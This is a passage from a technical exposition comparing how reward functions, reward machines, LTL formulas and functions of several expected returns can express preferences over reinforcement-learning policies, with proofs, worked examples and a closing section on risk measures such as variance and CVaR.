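Subramani and colleagues compare the formalisms by looking for orderings that one can express and another can't. In one example, the environment has a single state and three actions, A, B and C. These could represent a guard robot checking one of three rooms at each step. The designer writes the formula "eventually A, and eventually B, and eventually C".

A memoryless policy consists of three probabilities, a, b and c, that add up to 1. If all three are positive, the robot eventually checks every room with probability 1, so the policy scores 1. Every other policy scores 0, so the formula doesn't rank policies within either group.

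No function of one expected return gives this ordering. The policies form a triangle. At each corner the robot checks only one room, along the edges it neglects at least one, and inside the triangle it checks all three. The expected return is

J = (aR_A + bR_B + cR_C) / (1 − γ),

which is linear in the probabilities. Policies with the same expected return therefore lie on a straight line across the triangle, or fill the whole triangle if the three rewards are equal. Any line through the inside of a triangle also meets its edges. So some incomplete patrol has the same expected return as a complete one, and f has to give them the same score. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, for instance, a robot that always checks room B has the same expected return as one that picks rooms with equal probability.

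Three reward signals solve the problem. Each gives a reward of 1 for checking a different room, so the expected returns are a/(1 − γ), b/(1 − γ) and c/(1 − γ). The outer function is 1 if all three are positive and 0 otherwise, which gives the same ordering as the formula. Two signals would also be enough, because the three expected returns always add up to 1/(1 − γ).

A reward machine can also separate complete patrols from incomplete ones. It records which rooms the robot has checked, gives a reward of 1 when the robot completes the patrol, and gives no reward after that. An incomplete patrol has a return of 0 and a complete one has a return above 0, so by the triangle argument no function of one expected return can match this ordering either.

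However, the value under the reward machine also depends on speed. Waiting for an event that happens with probability q at each step multiplies the reward by γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)) on average. If the robot picks rooms with equal probability, its first check always finds a new room. The chance of finding a new one is then 2/3 per step until it finds the second room, and 1/3 per step until it finds the third. With γ = ½ the two factors are 2/5 and 1/4, so the policy is worth 1/10. A policy that checks room A 98 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time is worth only about 0.0003, although the formula ranks the two policies equally.

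### Never leaving the dock

No other machine could reproduce the tie, and the earlier dock example shows why. At each step, a robot at the dock leaves for good with probability p. The designer wants it never to leave, and writes "always not leaving". A robot with p = 0 scores 1. A robot with any positive p eventually leaves with probability 1, so it scores 0. Never leaving therefore ranks first, and all other policies tie.

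Subramani and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine can express this ordering. Let V(p) be the value of a policy under some machine, and let c be the largest reward, positive or negative, that the machine can pay. The probability that the robot is still at the dock after the step at time t is (1 − p)^(t+1). In that case, its reward at time t is the same as if it always stayed. Otherwise the reward differs by at most 2c. Adding up the differences over all times, with the usual discounts, gives

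|V(p) − V(0)| ≤ 2c × Σ γ^t (1 − (1 − p)^(t+1)) = 2cp / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γp)).

The right-hand side approaches 0 as p approaches 0. So if all policies with positive p had the same value, V(0) would also equal that value, and staying forever could not rank above them.

The reason is that discounted values vary continuously with a memoryless policy in any finite environment. A small change to the policy hardly affects the first few hundred steps, and discounting makes the later steps contribute almost nothing to the value. So if all of the guard robot's complete patrols had the same value under a machine, incomplete patrols would have that value too, because there are complete patrols arbitrarily close to them.

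A function f of one expected return can express the dock ordering. If leaving gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the expected return is p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which is 0 only if p is 0. The designer sets f to 1 when the expected return is 0 and to 0 otherwise. This works because f jumps at 0. The expected return is itself a discounted value, so a continuous f would fail for the same reason as the reward machine.

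Probably few designers would want that jump. If each stay instead earns a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99, a robot that leaves with probability 1 per cent at each step gets about half of the maximum value, and one that leaves with probability one in a million gets 99.99 per cent. The formula gives both robots 0, the same as a robot that leaves at once.

In other environments, the step function can also fail to separate policies that the formula ranks differently. If every policy carries some risk of entering a forbidden state, the formula ranks a policy with a 10 per cent risk above one with a 90 per cent risk. A function that is 1 only when the expected return is exactly 0 gives both policies the same value.

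### Ranking three deterministic policies

An LTL formula is either true or false of a run. If the environment is deterministic and has one starting state, a deterministic policy produces a single run, so its score is 0 or 1. Among any three such policies, at least two tie. LTL therefore can't strictly rank three robots if one always checks room A, another always checks room B and the third always checks room C.

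Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give this ranking. Reward machines and functions of one expected return can express it too, since both include Markov reward as a special case.

This weakness matters whenever a designer wants degrees of success. When outcomes are certain, a designer can't use a single formula to rank delivering in ten steps above delivering in twenty, and delivering in twenty above never delivering. LTL can grade random policies more finely. For example, the formula "A" is true if the robot checks room A at the first step, so each policy's score is its probability of doing that.

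### Thresholds on probabilities

A step function of one expected return can express the earlier preference for choosing A over B with probability at least ½, but no trajectory utility can. So no reward machine or LTL formula can express it either, whatever its size.

The patrol formula separates policies by whether three probabilities are positive. It can do this because the guard robot repeats its choice forever, so any room it has a positive probability of checking is certain to be checked at some point. A robot that chooses only once may never check a room, even if it had a positive probability of doing so.

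The table sets out the results, together with the exclusive-or ordering from earlier, which all three formalisms can express.

| Ordering | Function of one expected return | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions in two states (exclusive-or) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complete patrols beat incomplete ones | No: some of each have the same expected return | Yes | Yes |
| Complete patrols beat incomplete ones, with ties within each group | No: same reason | No: values are continuous | Yes |
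| Never leaving the dock is best, and all else ties | Yes, if f has a jump | No: values are continuous | Yes |
| Strict ranking of three deterministic policies | Yes | Yes | No: only two truth values |
| A with probability at least ½, otherwise indifferent | Yes, if f has a jump | No: linear in the trajectory lottery | No: linear in the trajectory lottery |

Of the orderings in the table, Markov reward can express only the strict ranking of three deterministic policies. Functions of expected returns can express all of them, using up to three reward signals.

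### Writing a specification once

That last result is limited because the designer may choose a new objective for each environment. In the one-state environment, where the agent chooses afresh at every step, "all three expected returns are positive" orders policies the same way as "eventually A, and eventually B, and eventually C". But the two objectives disagree about a delivery robot that picks one of three routes at random at the start and then keeps to it. All three expected returns are positive, so the outer function scores the robot 1. The formula scores it 0, because no run includes more than one route.

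In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue that designers need specifications that keep their meaning when the environment changes. They compare a reward function to a program that takes the environment as input and outputs the agent's policy, and a good program should work on every input.

In their example, an agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state. It has two options:

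- Action 1 always takes it through a bad state and then to the goal.
- Action 2 usually takes it safely to the goal, but with probability p it slips into another bad state and stays there forever.

Action 2 is better for every p below 1, because action 1 never succeeds. Littman and colleagues give the goal a reward of 1 and every step in a bad state a reward of −r, with γ = 0.8. Action 1 is then worth 0.8 − r, and action 2 is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, since the penalty for being stuck adds up to r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. Action 2 wins if

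r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

With p = 0.1, any penalty r above 0.16 makes action 2 preferable. With p = 0.3, no penalty does, because increasing r lowers the expected return of action 2 more than that of action 1. The formula "(not bad) until goal" favours action 2 in both cases.

Markov reward can also make action 2 optimal in this example. At p = 0.3, the designer could lower the discount factor to 0.5 and use any penalty above 0.375. They could also keep γ = 0.8 and put a penalty of 1 on the first bad state and none on the trap. Action 2 would then be optimal for every p below 1, but the designer would need to know which bad state is the trap. With a reward machine that ends the run without reward at the first bad state, action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 0.8(1 − p), so the designer doesn't need to know p or the layout.

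Littman and colleagues also write formulas for several standard test problems. A car climbing a hill should "eventually" be at the top, and a cart balancing a pole should "always" keep it from falling. A taxi should eventually have its passenger on board and, from then on, eventually deliver them. A pendulum should "eventually always" be upright. They then tried a variant of LTL on two small grids of coloured cells, where the task was to reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then reach a green cell. In the second grid, which used the same formula, blue cells formed a partial wall between red and green. An agent following the best policy went round the wall on the way to red and straight through it on the way to green, because blue cells were forbidden only until it reached red.

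A specification can carry over to a new environment only if its terms are defined there. The formulas that Subramani and colleagues consider refer to individual transitions, so they have no meaning in an environment with different states. Littman and colleagues instead use labels such as "red" and "goal", which someone has to attach to each new environment.

### Unknown transition probabilities

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) study an intermediate case, in which the designer knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities. They ask whether one can translate a formula into rewards so that, whatever the probabilities are, every policy optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the formula. This requires less than matching the whole ordering, but the same translation has to work in many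 environments.

No single discounted reward machine gives the highest value to the policy most likely to satisfy the formula in every environment, even when the formula is "eventually goal". Suppose a robot can choose between a short route and a waiting room. The short route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end. In the waiting room, the door to the goal opens with probability 0.001 at each step. The waiting room is better under the formula, because the robot eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. But if the machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.99, the short route has a value of 0.9 and the waiting room only about 0.09. A designer who knows the probabilities can raise γ to 0.9999, which raises the waiting room's value to about 0.909. But if the door opens with probability 0.0001, that value falls to about 0.5, and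 the short route again has the higher value.

Alur and colleagues prove that every discounted machine has this problem. If the door never opens and the short route always succeeds, the machine must give the short route a higher value by some margin. Discounted values vary continuously with the transition probabilities, so the short route still has the higher value when the door has a tiny chance of opening and the short route has a tiny chance of failing. But in that environment, only the waiting room leads to the goal with certainty. The proof doesn't assume the machine is finite, so it also covers discounted rewards that depend on the entire history.

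Long-run averages avoid the difficulty. A machine can give a reward of 0 until the robot reaches the goal and 1 at every step after that. The average reward per step then equals the probability of reaching the goal, however long it takes. This machine depends only on labels, so the designer can use it in any environment. But Alur and colleagues show that no such machine works for "always eventually b", which requires b to happen infinitely often. When b is rare enough, a finite machine gives almost the same average reward as if b never happened. The average therefore ranks a policy with a probability just below 1 of producing b constantly above one that is certain to keep producing b, but rarely.

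They left open whether a machine could succeed if it took the environment's states and actions as input as well as the labels. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it can, for every LTL formula and without knowledge of the transition probabilities. The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible. The machine tracks the run's progress on the formula. It gives a reward of 1 per step in the long run only if the agent settles into a set of states, with one prescribed action in each, where the formula is guaranteed to be true. Such a machine works for all transition probabilities, but the designer needs a new one if the states change.

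The paper also proves that the machine's memory is necessary, even if the designer knows the probabilities. If the reward can't depend on the past, a car that visits the petrol station once and then drives on forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits it.

### The cost of exact formulas

Formulas that keep their meaning in every environment can be very hard to learn from experience. Littman and colleagues describe an agent that should stay in a good state forever and has two actions. If the first action keeps it there with probability 1 at each step and the second with probability 0.999999, always taking the first keeps it there forever with probability 1, and always taking the second does so with probability 0. Swapping the per-step probabilities swaps these results, so the agent has to learn which action never fails, but no finite number of trials can distinguish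 a probability of 1 from one slightly below it.

Alur and colleagues prove a general version of this. For formulas that require an agent always to avoid something, no learning algorithm can guarantee in advance, even with high probability, a limit on how often it will propose a poor policy, although such guarantees exist for discounted rewards. An outer function that jumps at 0 has the same problem as these formulas, because no finite sample can show that an expected return is exactly 0. A jump at ½ is less of a problem, because the designer can aim for a probability of 0.55 to leave a margin for error.

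The remedy that Littman and colleagues propose is geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a small, constant chance of expiring at every step. "Always stay at the dock" then means staying until the operator expires. If the operator survives each step with probability μ, a robot that leaves with probability p succeeds with probability

(1 − μ)(1 − p) / (1 − μ(1 − p)).

This equals the discounted value of a reward of 1 − μ for each stay, with γ = μ, so in this case geometric LTL is an ordinary Markov reward. It is continuous and learnable, but it no longer expresses "never". For "eventually goal", it again ranks the short, risky route above the waiting room.

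Some functions of expected returns carry over to new environments as well as any formula does. "Make the worst-off user's expected return as high as possible" keeps its meaning wherever the designer can specify what each user is rewarded for. Some instructions, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", have no LTL formula that works in every environment, because whether a run satisfies a formula depends only on what happens in that run. A robot might make the same journey in two buildings and be able to get back in only one.

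## How far unlimited reward signals reach

In the examples so far, functions of at most three expected returns have matched every reward machine and LTL formula. Subramani and colleagues proved a more general result for memoryless policies. If the designer can use any number of reward signals and any outer function, functions of expected returns can express every ordering that trajectory utilities can, and therefore every ordering that reward machines and LTL can.

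The theorem shows that three formalisms are equally expressive. The first scores a policy by a function of several expected returns, the second by a function of its occupancy measure, and the third by a function of its trajectory lottery, which is the probability distribution over trajectories that the policy produces.

### From expected returns to trajectories

The proof shows that a long enough list of expected returns contains all the information in the trajectory lottery.

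1. Give each possible transition its own reward signal, which pays 1 for that transition and 0 for every other. The expected return on the signal for transition x is then m(x), so the list of expected returns is the occupancy measure.
2. Add up the entries for each state s and action a to get m(s,a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a in s. Then add these up over the actions to get m(s). A memoryless policy takes a with the same probability on every visit to s, so that probability is m(s,a)/m(s). This works for every state that the policy ever visits.
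3. The probability that a run opens with a particular sequence of states and actions is a product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Step 2 supplies the action probabilities, and the environment supplies the rest. Behaviour in unvisited states makes no difference, because any opening that includes such a state has probability 0. The probabilities of all possible openings make up the trajectory lottery.
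4. So for any way of scoring trajectory lotteries, there is an outer function f that takes the list of expected returns, works out the lottery and gives its score.

In the other direction, the trajectory lottery determines every expected return, so functions of expected returns can't express more than functions of trajectory lotteries.

A trajectory utility ranks policies by E[u(ξ)], which depends only on the lottery, so some f matches it. For example, a dock robot that leaves with probability p at each step stays exactly once with probability p(1 − p). Using one signal for staying and one for leaving, the designer can write this as

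f = m(stay) × m(leave) / (m(stay) + m(leave))².

For the robot that tosses a fair coin at each step, both expected returns are 2/3 when γ = ½, so f = (4/9)/(16/9) = ¼, as it should be.

The published proof needs two small repairs. Step 2 takes the ratio of how often a policy reaches the same next state through two different actions. This doesn't work at the dock, where staying leads back to the dock and leaving leads to the field, so the two actions share no next state. Dividing by the state's total occupancy avoids the problem, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* recovers policies from occupancy measures this way. The published lemma also allows a discount factor of 0, for which the occupancy measure records only the first transition. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the designer can choose a positive discount factor.

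The signals in this construction are the same for every goal, so all the information about the goal is in f. To match an LTL formula, f has to reconstruct the policy's behaviour and calculate the probability that the policy satisfies the formula. The theorem proves that such a function exists, but it may be hard to write down or optimise.

### Rankings without scores, and states never visited

Functions of several expected returns can express 12 of the 17 formalisms, including themselves. The 12 also include rewards with an extra term for the policy's action probabilities, because step 2 recovers those probabilities wherever they matter. The other five are rankings of return vectors, rankings of occupancy measures, rankings of trajectory lotteries, functions that score policies directly, and arbitrary rankings of policies.

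The first three of these drop the requirement that each policy has a real-valued score. Subramani and colleagues proved that the three are equally expressive, using the same steps as before. They can also express lexicographic priority, which no real-valued score can.

Suppose a robot takes action A at the first step with probability p, and action B at the second step with probability q. One signal gives a reward of 1 for A and the other gives a reward of 1 for B, so the expected returns are p and γq. The designer ranks policies by p and uses q only to break ties. Suppose some score F(p, q) gave this ranking.

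1. For each p, F(p, 1) is higher than F(p, 0), so the numbers between them form an interval of positive length.
2. If p′ is greater than p, then F(p′, 0) is higher than F(p, 1), so the intervals for different values of p don't overlap.
3. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction. Choosing one fraction from each interval gives a different fraction for every p.
4. There are uncountably many values of p between 0 and 1 but only countably many fractions, which is a contradiction.

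The argument doesn't depend on how F is calculated, so it rules out every formalism that gives policies real-valued scores. But it relies on infinitely fine differences in p. If the robot's probabilities are always multiples of 1/1,000, the score 1,001p + q gives the lexicographic ranking, because the smallest gain in p adds 1.001 and q can add at most 1. This score is a weighted sum, so an ordinary Markov reward can express it.

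A function that scores policies directly can express preferences about states that the agent never visits, because it can give different scores to two policies that differ only in what they do in those states. No function or ranking of expected returns can separate such policies, because their expected returns are the same. But a ranking of return vectors can express lexicographic priority, which a function that scores policies directly can't, so neither can express everything that the other can.

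A designer may have good reason to care about such states. For example, they may want a robot to behave well in a fire, even if the modelled environment never produces one. They can change the environment so that a few runs start with a fire. Every policy then visits that state with positive probability, so its behaviour there affects its expected returns.

### How many signals are needed

For an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the construction uses up to 400 signals, one for each transition. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, 30 are enough.

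First, the designer can use one signal for each pair of a state and an action, because the transition probabilities determine how often each pair leads to each next state. That leaves 40 signals. Second, every visit to a state is either the start of a run or an arrival from another step, so the occupancy measure satisfies one equation for each state:

m(s) = μ(s) + γ × (the sum over all s′ and a′ of m(s′,a′) × P(s given s′,a′)),

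where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and P is the transition probability. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* uses these equations, known as the Bellman flow equations, to describe the polytope of occupancy measures.

Suppose the designer has signals for only three of the four actions in each state. The ten missing numbers then have to satisfy ten equations. If there were two solutions, their difference d would satisfy

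d(s) = γ × (the sum over all s′ of d(s′) × P(s given s′ and the fourth action)).

The transition probabilities out of each state add up to 1, so the total size of the right-hand side is at most γ times the total size of d. Since γ is less than 1, d must be 0, so the 30 signals determine the whole occupancy measure. In general, the designer needs at most one signal for each state-action pair, leaving out one action in each state.

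If the agent can reach every state, 29 signals are too few to distinguish all policies. The ten flow equations leave 30 independent directions in which the 40 entries of the occupancy measure m(s,a) can change. Each expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so all 29 stay the same in at least one of these directions. If a policy gives every action a positive probability, all 40 entries are positive, and a short step in that direction leads to the occupancy measure of another policy, which behaves differently but has the same 29 expected returns. No outer function can separate the two, whichever signals and discount factor the designer chooses.

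Like more contrived orderings, the simple LTL formula "eventually take every action in every state" needs all 30 signals if the agent can get from any state to any other. A policy that gives every action a positive probability scores 1. Suppose we move its occupancy measure in the direction that doesn't change any of the 29 expected returns. The entries of the occupancy measure always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so some must fall as others rise, and eventually one reaches 0. The policy at that point never takes a certain action in a certain state, so it scores 0 even though its 29 expected returns are the same as the first policy's. By the same argument, a guard robot's task of checking all n rooms needs n − 1 signals.

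The number of signals needed grows quickly with the size of the environment. If a state consists of 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million states, and with four actions the designer may need more than three million signals. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible and suggest repeating the comparison with a limit below the number of transitions. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 400 transitions, but a designer who knows the transition probabilities never needs more than 30 signals, so a limit of 30 or more would change nothing. Many goals need far fewer signals than the maximum. The exclusive-or task needs one, and max-min needs one for each user.

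Using all 400 signals also means that the outer function f can be chosen without knowing the environment's probabilities. If m(s,a,s′) is the entry for the transition from s through a to s′, then m(s,a,s′)/m(s,a) is the probability of that transition, and the flow equations give the starting probabilities. A single f can therefore match a given trajectory utility on the memoryless policies of every environment with the same states and actions. No discounted reward machine can do this for the formula "eventually goal", because each one favours the wrong policy for some transition probabilities, as Alur and colleagues proved.

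### Restrictions on the outer function

The theorem allows any outer function f, even a very irregular one. Subramani and colleagues list conditions that future work could impose, such as limiting precision or requiring f to be continuous, monotonic or computable.

A continuous function f of expected returns can't express the ordering of policies given by some LTL formulas, such as "never leave the dock", however many reward signals it uses. This is because every expected return varies continuously with a memoryless policy's action probabilities. A step function of a single expected return can express that ordering.

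The same example rules out some long-run averages. When the robot earns 1 each time it stays, its average reward per step is 1 if it never leaves and 0 if it has any positive chance of leaving.

Continuous functions of enough expected returns can still express every reward machine. If two policies have nearly the same occupancy measure, their action probabilities must be similar in the states that the first policy visits. They may behave very differently in other states, but the second policy rarely reaches those. The two policies are therefore about equally likely to produce any given opening of a run, and discounting makes the later steps unimportant. So the value under a reward machine is a continuous function of the occupancy measure.

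A designer might instead require f to be monotonic, meaning that it never falls when one expected return rises and the others don't fall. This is a severe restriction when there is only one signal, because f then can't reverse the order in which expected return ranks any two policies. It rules out nothing when there is a signal for every transition. The expected returns on those signals always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so one can rise only if another falls, and the condition never applies to any two policies. Monotonicity is a meaningful requirement only if each signal measures something the designer wants more of, such as one user's benefit.

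Limited precision matters most in states that a policy seldom visits. If m(s) is 0.001 and the designer's estimate of m(s,a) could be off by 0.0005, the resulting estimate of the probability that the policy takes a in s could be off by 0.5. An LTL formula or trajectory utility may still depend heavily on what happens in such a state, for example if it is an emergency that ends the run.

### Policies with memory

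The restriction to memoryless policies matters more than either of the other conditions, because the theorem is false without it. Suppose there is a single state with two actions, A and B, and the discount factor is 0.9. One agent tosses a fair coin at the start and repeats the chosen action forever, so it needs to remember which action it chose. Another tosses the coin at every step.

At any given step, each agent takes A with probability ½. Its expected discounted number of A's is therefore ½ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5, and the same is true of B. So the two agents have the same expected return on every signal, and they would under any other discount factor too.

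A reward machine can distinguish the agents by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its previous action. The agent that tosses once earns this reward at every step after the first, for a discounted return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The agent that tosses at every step earns it half the time, for an expected return of 4.5. The LTL formula "always A or always B" also distinguishes them, because the first agent satisfies it with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.

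| | Toss once and repeat | Toss afresh each step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted number of A | 5 | 5 |
| Expected discounted number of B | 5 | 5 |
| Value under the reward machine | 9 | 4.5 |
| Probability of "always A or always B" | 1 | 0 |

The proof of the theorem fails at step 2. Dividing m(s,a) by m(s) gives ½ for both agents, which is the average frequency of each action. This ratio fully describes the behaviour of the agent that tosses again each time, but it leaves out that the other agent's first action determines all its later ones.

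Suppose the car that should visit a petrol station exactly once turns in at the first step and then drives on forever. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted number of turns into the station is 1, and its expected discounted number of decisions to drive on is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. Suppose a second, memoryless car turns in with probability 1/(1 + 8.1), or about 11 per cent, whenever it is on the road. It has the same expected return as the first car on every reward signal, even though it keeps returning to the station forever. Any objective computed from expected returns that makes the first car optimal therefore also makes the second one optimal.

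Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that a reward machine can distinguish history-dependent policies with the same occupancy measure. They provide a second table of comparisons for such policies, but it leaves open 34 of the 272 pairs of different formalisms. All 34 concern what functions or rankings of expected returns or occupancy measures can express.

The coin example shows that the answer is no in 20 of the open cases. For example, functions of expected returns cannot express reward machines or LTL once policies can have memory. The answer is yes in another six, because a policy's occupancy measure determines its expected returns whether or not the policy has memory. The last eight concern long-run averages and rewards with a term for action probabilities.

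| Formalism | Can functions of enough expected returns express it for memoryless policies? | And for all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Yes | Yes |
| Functions of the occupancy measure | Yes | Yes |
| Reward machines | Yes | No |
| LTL | Yes | No |
| Trajectory utilities | Yes | No |
| Functions of the trajectory lottery | Yes | No |

When policies can have memory, trajectory utilities and objectives built from expected returns can each express orderings that the other can't. A step function of one expected return can express a preference for choosing A with probability at least ½, which trajectory utilities still can't.

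### Why memory cannot improve expected returns

The two cars tie because, as shown earlier, every policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. This is also why objectives computed from expected returns can't express goals that require memory. The result is classical and extends beyond finite environments. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, state it for any fixed starting distribution, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) constructs the matching policy for a very general class of state spaces. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites a related result for the best trade-offs between several signals, although the policies it calls "Markov" may also depend on time.

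Skalse and Abate suggest that max-min may need memory. In their example, an agent chooses at each step between an action that gives a reward of 1 on the first signal and one that gives a reward of 1 on the second.

With γ = 0.9, the two expected returns always add up to 10, so the lower one can't exceed 5. An agent without memory can reach this limit by tossing a fair coin at every step, which gives expected returns of (5, 5). A policy with memory therefore can't raise the lower return any further.

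The policy that Skalse and Abate have in mind, which always favours the signal with the lower discounted total so far, is also optimal. It gives 1 to the first signal, then 0.9 and 0.81 to the second, then 0.729 to the first, and so on. After each step, the gap between the totals is at most the size of the latest reward, so it shrinks to 0. Both returns are therefore exactly 5 on every run, but under max-min of expected returns the policy only ties with the coin.

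Their intuition is correct if the agent can't randomise, and also under ESR. Without randomisation, the only memoryless policies are to take the first action forever or the second forever. Both score 0, so the agent needs memory to reach 5. Under ESR, the balancing agent still scores 5, but the agent that tosses coins scores only about 4.1, because its tosses rarely balance exactly. Skalse and Abate's theorem about weighted sums has a separate proof that doesn't depend on the remark.

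The classical result also requires all the signals to have the same discount factor, as they do in both papers' definitions. If the discount factors differ, max-min can require memory. Suppose the first signal gives a reward of 1 for action A and has a discount factor of 0, so only the first step counts, while the second gives a reward of 1 for action B and has a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that takes A once and B forever after has expected returns of 1 and 9, so its lower return is 1. A memoryless agent that takes A with probability p has expected returns of p and 10(1 − p), and the lower of these is at most about 0.91, reached at p = 10/11.

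The matching policy usually has to randomise. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so they produce only finitely many return vectors. Feinberg and Piunovskiy note that the full set of reachable vectors consists of exactly the mixtures of these. For the delivery robot with three routes, the reachable vectors form a triangle with corners at (9, 1), (5, 4) and (3, 8), and the best point under max-min lies on the edge between (9, 1) and (3, 8).

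Feinberg and Piunovskiy proved that in environments they call atomless, deterministic memoryless policies can reach every return vector that any policy can. An environment is atomless if no single state ever has a positive probability of being the first or the next. Policies don't need to randomise there because they can use the environment's own randomness. For example, if a robot's state included a temperature reading that varied randomly and continuously, the robot could choose its route by whether the reading's sixth decimal digit was odd or even.

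## Risk over the distribution of returns

Many designers care about how much returns vary between runs as well as their average. Suppose a robot chooses at the start between a safe job, which always returns 5, and a gamble, which returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected return of 5, so every function of that expected return gives them the same score.

A second reward signal can separate them. If it gives 1 for choosing the gamble, a robot that gambles with probability p has expected returns of 5 and p, and the designer can subtract the second from the first as a penalty. This penalty is proportional to the variance of the return, which is 25p. But the signal only marks an action that the designer already knows to be risky, and doesn't measure risk. If the gamble's prizes changed to 6 and 4, the variance would fall to p and the penalty would stay the same. If the safe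 job became risky, choosing it would still carry no penalty.

For memoryless policies, enough signals determine the whole trajectory lottery, and therefore any measure of risk. This fails for policies with memory. The earlier agent that tosses a coin once and repeats its action has the same expected return on every signal as the agent that tosses afresh at every step. If action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, with γ = 0.9, both agents average 5. But the first agent's return is either 10 or 0, with a variance of 25, while the second agent's return has a variance of ¼(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.25/0.19, or about 1.32.

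### Three measures of risk

The variance of a return G is its average squared distance from the mean:

Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²] = E[G²] − (E[G])².

A designer who dislikes variance can maximise E[G] − c·Var(G) for some positive c. The variance depends on E[G²], and squaring a sum of rewards produces products of rewards from different times. The average of these products depends on which rewards occur together in the same run, which the occupancy measure does not record. For example, the agent that tosses once earns 1 at both of any two steps with probability ½, while the agent that tosses afresh at each step does so with probability ¼.

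Exponential utility scores a policy by −E[e^(−βG)], where a larger β means more risk aversion. The guaranteed return with the same score, −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)], is easier to interpret, and much of the literature calls it entropic risk.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 0.05, for example, it is the average over the worst 5 per cent.

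The table applies all three to the two coin-tossing agents and to the earlier agent that balances its discounted totals and so gets exactly 5 on every run. The three agents have the same occupancy measure.

| Agent | Mean | Variance | Certain equivalent, β = 0.1 | CVaR, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once and repeat | 5 | 25 | 3.80 | 0 |
| Toss afresh each step | 5 | 1.32 | 4.93 | about 4.1 |
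| Balance the totals | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Exponential utility is the average of a function of each run's return, so it is a trajectory utility and satisfies the independence axiom.

A designer who only wants low variance can be indifferent between two options but prefer one of them once each is mixed with the same third option. A certain 0 and a certain 10 both have a variance of 0, but if each is mixed half and half with a certain 0, the first still has a variance of 0 and the second has a variance of 25. Subtracting c times the variance from the mean can also lead the designer to reject a gamble that never returns less than the alternative. With c = 1, a certain 0 scores 0 and an even gamble between 10 and 0 scores 5 − 25 = −20, so the designer chooses the certain 0.

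CVaR also violates independence. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at α = ½, where CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes. A certain 0 has a CVaR of 0, so it is preferred to an even chance of −1 or 2, which has a CVaR of −1. If each option is mixed half and half with a certain 2, the preference reverses. The worst half of the first mixture is all 0s, so its CVaR is 0. The second mixture yields −1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so its worst half is an equal blend of −1 and 2, and its CVaR is ½.

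### A family of trajectory utilities

Although no single trajectory utility matches CVaR, a family of them does. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for it:

CVaR = the maximum over η of E[η − (1/α) max(η − G, 0)].

For any fixed threshold η, the expression in square brackets is a trajectory utility that penalises runs whose return is below η. A designer can maximise CVaR by finding the best policy for each threshold and then choosing the threshold with the highest score.

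The formula also explains the reversal. At a threshold of 0, the certain 0 scores 0 and the even chance of −1 or 2 scores −1. At a threshold of 2, the certain 0 scores −2 and the gamble scores −1, so the gamble is better. Each of these utilities satisfies independence, but mixing in the certain 2 raises the threshold that determines the comparison from 0 to 2.

(Liu and colleagues also define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile. This can be wrong when returns take only a few values. For the gamble between 10 and 0 at α = 0.75, it gives 5, while the worst three-quarters of runs really average 3.33, as the threshold formula confirms.)

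The same approach works for the other two measures. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study objectives of the form

the maximum over b of b + E[u(G − b)],

where u is a concave function that never decreases. Different choices of u give the mean, entropic risk, CVaR and a version of mean minus variance.

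| Objective | Trajectory utilities needed |
|---|---|
| Exponential utility | One: −e^(−βG) |
| Mean minus c times variance | One for each target b: G − c(G − b)² |
| CVaR | One for each threshold η: η − (1/α) max(η − G, 0) |

Exponential utility needs only one because changing b multiplies e^(−β(G − b)) by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Wang and colleagues' version of mean minus variance uses u(t) = t − ct² up to its peak at t = 1/(2c) and keeps u constant after that. This removes the odd choice about the lottery ticket, because with c = 1 the gamble between 10 and 0 scores ¼ and a certain 0 scores 0. Their version agrees with the ordinary one only if no return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c), although they list the two as the same.

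In both families, a policy's score is the highest of several averages, each linear in the probability distribution over trajectories, so a mixture of two policies never scores higher than the better of the two. Max-min violates independence in the opposite direction, because it scores some coin tosses between two policies higher than either policy.

### Risk aversion in the reward function

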